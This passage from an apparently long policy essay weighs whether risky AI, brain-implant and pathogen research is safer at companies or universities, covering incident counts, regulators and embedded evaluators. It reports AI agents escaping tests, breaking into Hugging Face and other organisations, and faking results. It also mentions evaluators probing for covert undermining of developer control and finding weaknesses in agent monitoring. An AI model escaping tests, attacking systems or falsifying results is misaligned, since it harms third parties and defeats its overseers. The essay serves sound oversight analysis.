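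Some escapes can't be attributed to a single sector. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease spread to English farms from Pirbright, a site that a government-funded institute shared with Merial, a private vaccine company. Investigators thought the virus had probably leaked from the drains that both organisations used, but could not establish which of them had released it. The two organisations and the government had disagreed about who should pay to repair the drains.

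### Who noticed, and how late

The table shows how people outside the responsible organisation learned of each case.

| Case | Type of lab | Who noticed first? | How long before outsiders knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Company | The victim | A few days |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Company | The company, in a later review | About three months for the earliest case |
| Medicare portal, 2026 | Company | The company, in a later review | 83 days |
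| Neuralink's animals | Company, at first inside a public university | Staff; campaigners and reporters later publicised it | Up to several years |
| Reedley, 2022 | Company | A city officer | Unclear |
| Zurich experiment, 2024–25 | University | The researchers, who planned it | About four months from its start |
| Texas A&M, 2006 | University | The university, which did not report it | More than a year |
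| Lanzhou, 2019 | State-owned company | A neighbouring institute | Several months |

Hugging Face, a technology company that uses AI to detect intrusions, was the only victim to notice quickly without help. The Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. The cases support the critics' claim that private labs' errors can stay hidden for months, but they don't suggest that universities reveal theirs sooner. A public university deliberately stayed silent for longer than any other organisation in the table, except perhaps Neuralink.

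The table lists well-known cases and can't include incidents that never became public, so we can't use it to estimate how often incidents occur or how quickly a typical lab reports one.

### Why raw counts mislead

Deciding what counts as one incident is hard. Anthropic's disclosure was one announcement about three organisations, six test runs and a program that ran on 15 systems, so a reader could count it as 1, 3, 6 or more incidents. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a public database of AI incidents that appears to list the same three break-ins twice, as *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) and *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents at major developers, but it counts agents that faked results as well as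 agents that broke out of tests.

Under-reporting is the larger problem. California alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than either OpenAI or outside researchers had made public. OpenAI had published 27 such incidents when California sued, about a third of those it allegedly knew about. The allegation is untested, and IBTimes UK notes that it does not mean 80 successful attacks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the Hugging Face incident as the most severe OpenAI has identified, so the unpublished ones were probably milder.

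An invented example shows how much under-reporting can distort the comparison between companies and university labs. Suppose the public knows of 10 incidents at 5 companies and 10 at 500 university labs. That is 2 per company and 0.02 per university lab, a ratio of 100 to 1. If 80% of company incidents but only 10% of university incidents become public, the true totals are 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 for companies and 10 ÷ 0.1 = 100 for universities. That is 2.5 per company and 0.2 per university lab, a ratio of 12.5 to 1.

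The corrected ratio is the raw ratio multiplied by the universities' reporting rate and divided by the companies'. If the universities' reporting rate were only 0.8%, the two kinds of lab would have the same incident rate. If the companies' reporting rate were one-third, as the OpenAI figures loosely suggest, instead of 80%, the ratio would be 30 to 1.

Universities' AI incidents may come to light less often than companies' do. Journalists follow the leading AI companies closely, and Anthropic found its three cases only because it had kept the records of 141,006 runs and could search them, which few academic groups could do. But academic groups also run far fewer powerful agents, so the lack of a famous university case may mean that few incidents have happened there.

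The correction could go the other way in US biology, where NIH's accident-reporting rules cover universities more fully than companies. Universities can then look worse because more of their accidents are reported. If 80% of the universities' incidents and 10% of the companies' came to light, the ratio in the example would rise from 100:1 to 800:1.

### The amount of work and the size of the harm

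A company may have more incidents than a university lab because it does more hazardous work, not because it is less careful. In the example, suppose each company does 50 times as much hazardous work as each university lab, and the average company incident does 20 times as much harm as the average university one. The table corrects for these two differences one at a time.

| Measure | Companies | University labs | Companies to universities |
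|---|---|---|---|
| Known incidents per lab | 2 | 0.02 | 100 to 1 |
| Estimated true incidents per lab | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 to 1 |
| True incidents per unit of hazardous work | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1 to 4 |
| Harm per unit of hazardous work | 1 | 0.2 | 5 to 1 |
| Total harm from all the labs | 250 | 100 | 2.5 to 1 |

The companies look far worse on the first measure, four times safer on the second, and worse again on the third. The right measure depends on the question. Someone who wants to know which labs are more careful should look at incidents per unit of work, while a regulator with few inspectors might prefer harm per lab. The public is exposed to the total harm, which depends on both the number of labs and how each one behaves.

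Nobody has reliable figures for most of these rows. In AI, the number of test runs could roughly measure the amount of hazardous work. Anthropic's six bad runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that figure covers only one company's hacking tests, and a run with a weak model is less hazardous than one with a strong one. In biology, hours of work with each pathogen would be a reasonable measure, but no public total appears to exist for either sector.

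Severity is just as uneven. The Medicare breach made headlines around the world but apparently exposed no patient's records. An ordinary criminal attack on Medibank, an Australian health insurer, exposed the data of about 9.7 million current and former customers in 2022, according to Cyprus Mail. A database would count each as one incident. The deaths in this record come from biological incidents. None of the three AI cases is known to have injured anyone, although the agents that entered Hugging Face could have done much more damage with the access they had.

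Average severity can also mislead when the main worry is a very rare catastrophe, because a short record will probably not contain one. Suppose five companies have each run highly capable agents for one year without a catastrophe. If each company's annual risk were 45%, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that all five avoided one. At the usual 95% confidence level, the clean record rules out only annual risks above roughly 45% per company.

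A record of 500 university labs operating for 20 years without a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence. It would rule out an annual risk above about 0.03% per lab, but the chance that at least one of the 500 causes a catastrophe in a given year could still be as high as 14%. Both calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that the labs' risks are independent. The first assumption is clearly wrong for AI, because companies test more capable models each year.

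## Whether moving the work would reduce the risk

Nobody can tell from the incident record whether OpenAI's agents would have escaped from a university, or whether a company would have prevented the brucellosis infection at Texas A&M. Moving a project changes who pays for it, what the staff gain by finishing early, what they publish, which rules apply and how well the lab guards its secrets. Some of these changes make harm less likely and others more likely, so it helps to consider each one separately, assuming the same scientists, equipment and experiment.

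### A frontier AI training run

Imagine that a company hands a frontier training run to a university, along with the chips, the code and the engineers.

If a government grant replaces the investors and nothing else changes, the team no longer has to release a model to pay for its computing. It can test for longer, which should make harm less likely. That benefit disappears if the government wants the model quickly, perhaps to beat another country.

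Moving the work would also change staff incentives, but that probably matters less, because staff in both kinds of lab have a reason to hurry. Engineers who own shares lose money when a release is delayed, and academics lose credit when a rival publishes first.

If an AI team moved to a university, academic publishing habits would do the most damage. Publishing its methods would help other developers catch up sooner, and if the team also posted its model's weights, it could never regain control of them.

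Moving the work between a company and a university would change little legally, because no US law requires either to get permission to train a model. A New York university could use the state's exemption for academic research. California has no such exemption, so Stanford, with yearly revenue in the billions, would probably count as a large developer under a law that legislators wrote with technology companies in mind.

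Weaker security would make theft more likely. It might also mean fewer people watching the model, which could make it harder to notice agents like those that attacked Hugging Face.

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose haste at the company carries a 2% chance of disaster and the spread of the model carries another 1%. Moving the work to a university might halve the first risk and triple the second, raising the total from about 3% to 4%. If the university kept the weights secret and guarded them as well as the company did, the total would fall to about 2%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the change of funder, and a university could lose all of it by releasing the weights or guarding them less well.

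### A brain-implant trial

Moving Neuralink's trial to a university would change much less. The FDA and a review board would still have to approve it, and the same surgeons might well operate, since Neuralink already uses university hospitals.

An NIH grant would require the team to register the trial and post its results. This would not have kept the threads in place in Noland Arbaugh's brain, but it could protect later patients in other trials, because competing teams would hear about a fault sooner. Academic staff might also feel less pressure from an impatient founder, although they would have grant deadlines to meet.

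Participants could lose support for a working device at either a private or a university lab. An escrow fund to pay for their care after the trial would probably help them more than moving the work from one to the other.

### A pathogen experiment

Suppose a company with no federal money is altering a bird flu virus in a way that meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research. If NIH became the funder and nothing else changed, the project would have to stop, which is the largest effect of any single change in these three examples.

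If a project moves from a company to a university and the private sponsor keeps paying for it, the work can apparently continue, but a university with federal grants would have to apply its usual checks. These would make an accident less likely, assuming the company had no equivalent, and moving a project from a university to a company would remove them. However, academic scientists would be more eager to publish, which would increase the risk that someone else repeats the work.

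The table shows how each change would affect the likelihood of harm if a project moved from a company to a university.

| What changes | AI training run | Brain-implant trial | Pathogen experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Lower, unless the government is also racing | Little change | Much lower if NIH pays, because the work must stop |
| Staff incentives | Little change | Slightly lower | Slightly higher, since the work yields papers but few products |
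| Publication | Higher | Slightly lower for later patients | Higher for methods, lower for accidents |
| Legal trigger | Little change | Little change | Lower |
| Security | Higher | Little change | Little change for select agents |

The rows are not fully independent. Good security, for example, is worth little to a team that publishes everything.

### A pathogen regulator for every funder

In a New York Times essay of August 2026, published in Spanish as La Nación's *Advertencia de una experta*, the molecular biologist Alina Chan argued that neither researchers nor the agencies that fund them should set and enforce the rules for research that could start a pandemic. She wants to remove the most important difference in the pathogen example.

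Her proposed US regulator would be partly modeled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, an article on the campaigning news site The Defender, describes the plan. One national standard would cover everything from collecting a wild virus to modifying it, whoever funded the work. The regulator could stop experiments and investigate suspected accidents, and it would concentrate the riskiest work at secure sites away from cities.

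Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, has called for something similar for more than 20 years. *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (2025), from Texas A&M's Bush School, argues that better safety is in scientists' own interest, because a major accident could turn the public against the life sciences, as Three Mile Island turned many Americans against nuclear power. The Risky Research Review Act, a bill in the US Senate, would create an independent agency with $30 million a year. Chan calls it a starting point, because it would cover only federally funded research.

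Regulating research regardless of who funds it isn't enough by itself. By one account, Canada's rules already applied to the horsepox project no matter who paid, but they left the university to judge the risk, and the work went ahead. Chan's proposed regulator would also judge the risk independently of the institution doing the work, which may be the more valuable half of her proposal.

No regulator could prevent every incident. In March 2025 a worker at a government laboratory at Fort Detrick found a large hole in a sealed protective suit. Investigators concluded that someone had damaged it deliberately but could not establish who. Chan accepts that rules would not have prevented the sabotage. But the investigation also found serious safety failures unrelated to it, which suggests that regular outside inspections would find more.

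The best objection is that nobody has yet clearly defined which research needs stopping. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who favours stricter controls, thinks officials could apply the July 2026 policy anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. A national regulator would face the same difficulty, and its mistakes would stop useful work at every US laboratory, not only funded ones. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) reports that infectious-disease experts already fear the narrower policy will weaken preparations for the next outbreak.

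Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued for gain-of-function research in the Baltimore Sun that August. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function work with the dangerous kind, and asked for one example in which the dangerous kind had helped to produce a test, drug or vaccine. Chan doesn't know of any vaccine or treatment in use today that needed the dangerous kind.

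This reply is strong for enhanced viruses but weaker for natural ones, which Chan's regulator would also supervise from the moment of collection. Wain-Hobson himself points out that when Andes hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, scientists could reassure the public because they had already studied the virus. A new regulator would probably do the most good and the least harm if it began with enhancement experiments.

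### Do strict rules drive research elsewhere?

A US regulator would close the route from a university to an American company, but not the route abroad. Chan counts at least 53 laboratories of the highest biosafety level in 22 countries. She also describes a 2025 study in which scientists in China grew a newly found coronavirus in human airway cells, two levels below the strictest containment, apparently without breaking any rule. The United States has some influence over such work through its grants, materials and journals, but it can't inspect the laboratories.

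Research has moved in response to rules before. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect by comparing how scientists in the United States and elsewhere built on earlier discoveries. American output fell 35% to 40% below what they would have expected without the limit, mostly between 2001 and 2003. It then recovered, largely through scientists at elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners. The restriction therefore stopped or delayed some research and changed who did the rest.

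In a smaller but more alarming case, William Halford, a professor at Southern Illinois University, tested a live herpes vaccine on about 20 people on the Caribbean island of St Kitts in 2016. He ran the trial through his own company, without the FDA's permission or a review board's oversight. The virus could not have started a pandemic, but he avoided the rules of both his university and his country.

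Companies have also run many of their first human trials of medical devices outside the United States. In 2013 the FDA issued guidance that relaxed the rules for early feasibility studies, partly to bring such trials back, and brain-implant companies now benefit from that change.

These cases are imperfect guides to dangerous gain-of-function research. Stem cell research attracted donors, investors and $3 billion from California's voters, whereas making a virus more dangerous produces little to sell. Gain-of-function research therefore seems less likely to move to companies than to foreign government laboratories. It is too early to measure the effect of the 2026 policy.

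A rule can reduce total risk even if it drives some of the work elsewhere. Suppose a ban stops 60 of every 100 dangerous experiments and the other 40 move. Total risk rises only if the relocated experiments become, on average, more than 2.5 times as dangerous. Moving to a careless laboratory could easily make them that much more dangerous, but moving to a careful one abroad would not.

Some people worry more broadly about falling behind. A Hoover Institution paper argues that a country with a weak biotechnology sector would be unprepared for new biological threats and might depend on a hostile country for treatments. This is a good argument for keeping research on treatments at home, but a poor one for keeping experiments that have yet to lead to a treatment.

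So far, AI rules have more visibly affected where companies offer models than where they train them. In 2024, for example, Meta withheld some of its image-reading Llama models from the European Union because of uncertainty about the law, but it was not training them there.

### Public computing for universities

Governments can also move AI research towards universities by paying for the computers. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford policy brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), calls for much more public investment. By its figures, the AI industry worldwide invested over 225 times as much in 2021 as US agencies gave to academic AI research.

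Klyman and colleagues support the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a US programme that gives researchers access to computers, data and AI models. The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024. According to *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026), Congress has still not given it permanent legal authority, so it remains vulnerable to cuts in federal science funding. The CREATE AI Act, a bill that Klyman and colleagues favour, would give it that authority.

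One objection is that public computing would add frontier developers, any one of which could make the kind of mistake that the unilateralist's curse describes. The risk depends on how a programme divides its chips. Switzerland's national supercomputing centre has more than 10,000 advanced chips for academics. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a group with 100 of them would need about 80 years to reach the computing threshold in the US state laws, while a group with all of them would need less than ten months.

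A programme that shares its computer among many groups therefore creates no frontier developers. A programme that gives the whole computer to a single team might create one, but the people who allocate computing time could demand a safety review first. No outsider has that opportunity when a company trains a model in its own data centre.

Supporters reply that public computing increases independent scrutiny. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found some support for this in 104,226 scientific papers from 2018 to 2025. Researchers who had received hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to modify or build on an AI model and to choose one that anyone can download. Those with cloud credits from companies tended towards closed models, which they could use but not inspect. These associations may not be causal, since researchers who already prefer open models may be more likely to apply for supercomputer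 time.

The reply is also incomplete. More chips would let academics examine the internals of a downloadable model such as Llama, but they would also need OpenAI's permission to access the weights of its newest model and study it properly.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have begun to give such permission. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. The aim is for people with no stake in a release to see the same evidence as the company and tell the public what they conclude. This reduces secrecy but does not change the funder, the staff's incentives or the law.

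Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work. The six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public.

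METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping its competitors, which is a legitimate concern. Readers still have to take METR's word for much of the report. That is better than having only Anthropic's word, but it falls well short of a result other scientists can check.

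On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give some of the terms, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* summarises the tasks. The table compares the four assessors with two of Anthropic's evaluators.

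| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can redact evidence |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological part of a risk report | It needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly undermine their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may consult |
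| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in one very large training run, and the monitoring of agents | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The company's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Critics think these terms fall short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to more people.

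An evaluator who could read the messages might have connected the warnings that OpenAI missed before the attack on Hugging Face.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is glad that OpenAI chose credible partners when nobody was forcing it to, but says clearly that it has not kept Altman's promise. That seems right. Some evidence already suggests that outsiders find useful things even with limited time. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new weaknesses. Harm becomes less likely if OpenAI fixes them.

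The most serious objection is that the evaluators may not be independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes OpenAI for having the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. Both companies also choose their own evaluators, who may hesitate to offend a company that can decline to invite them back.

In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell, who works for a security firm, says he thinks six people can't audit a frontier lab. Anthropic has compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but large banks get whole teams of examiners, who work for regulators that can order a bank to change. Having a public body choose and pay the AI evaluators would remove much of the conflict of interest, and legislators could also let that body delay a release.

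### An international public laboratory

A laboratory funded by several governments would free frontier AI research from investors altogether. Proposals for such a laboratory differ so much on secrecy that some could reduce the risk and others increase it.

Stanford HAI's *Universities Must Reclaim AI Research for the Public Good* (2025), by four of the institute's leaders, favours openness and proposes university research centres on several continents that would share computing power, data, models and staff. Klyman and colleagues want new government-backed institutions to offer a "public option" for trustworthy AI. Their precedents include CERN, the European physics laboratory, which publishes its results, and Los Alamos, which designed nuclear weapons in secret.

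Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a closed version in 2023, called the Multinational AGI (artificial general intelligence) Consortium. It would operate under heavy security and be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. Its member governments would ban such development everywhere else.

The open network would help scientists and students, but it would probably do little about the most dangerous models, because companies would keep racing, with one more competitor and a new supply of free methods. The exclusive laboratory would end the race if the ban held, so it could reduce the risk much more. But a country that secretly broke the ban could overtake everyone who obeyed it, and China might never join.

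Either version would be expensive if it aimed for the frontier. Anthropic's cloud computing commitments alone average at least $45 billion a year, more than 20 times CERN's annual budget. Governments could afford this together, but they would expect results, and pressure from ministers might replace pressure from investors.

The exclusive laboratory would also need someone to supervise it. The governments that owned it would also write its rules, and the failures at Fort Detrick show that public ownership doesn't guarantee careful work. A separate international inspectorate, whose staff the laboratory did not choose, would partly solve this problem. Governments could also create the inspectorate first and send it into the existing companies, which would cost far less than building a laboratory to replace them.
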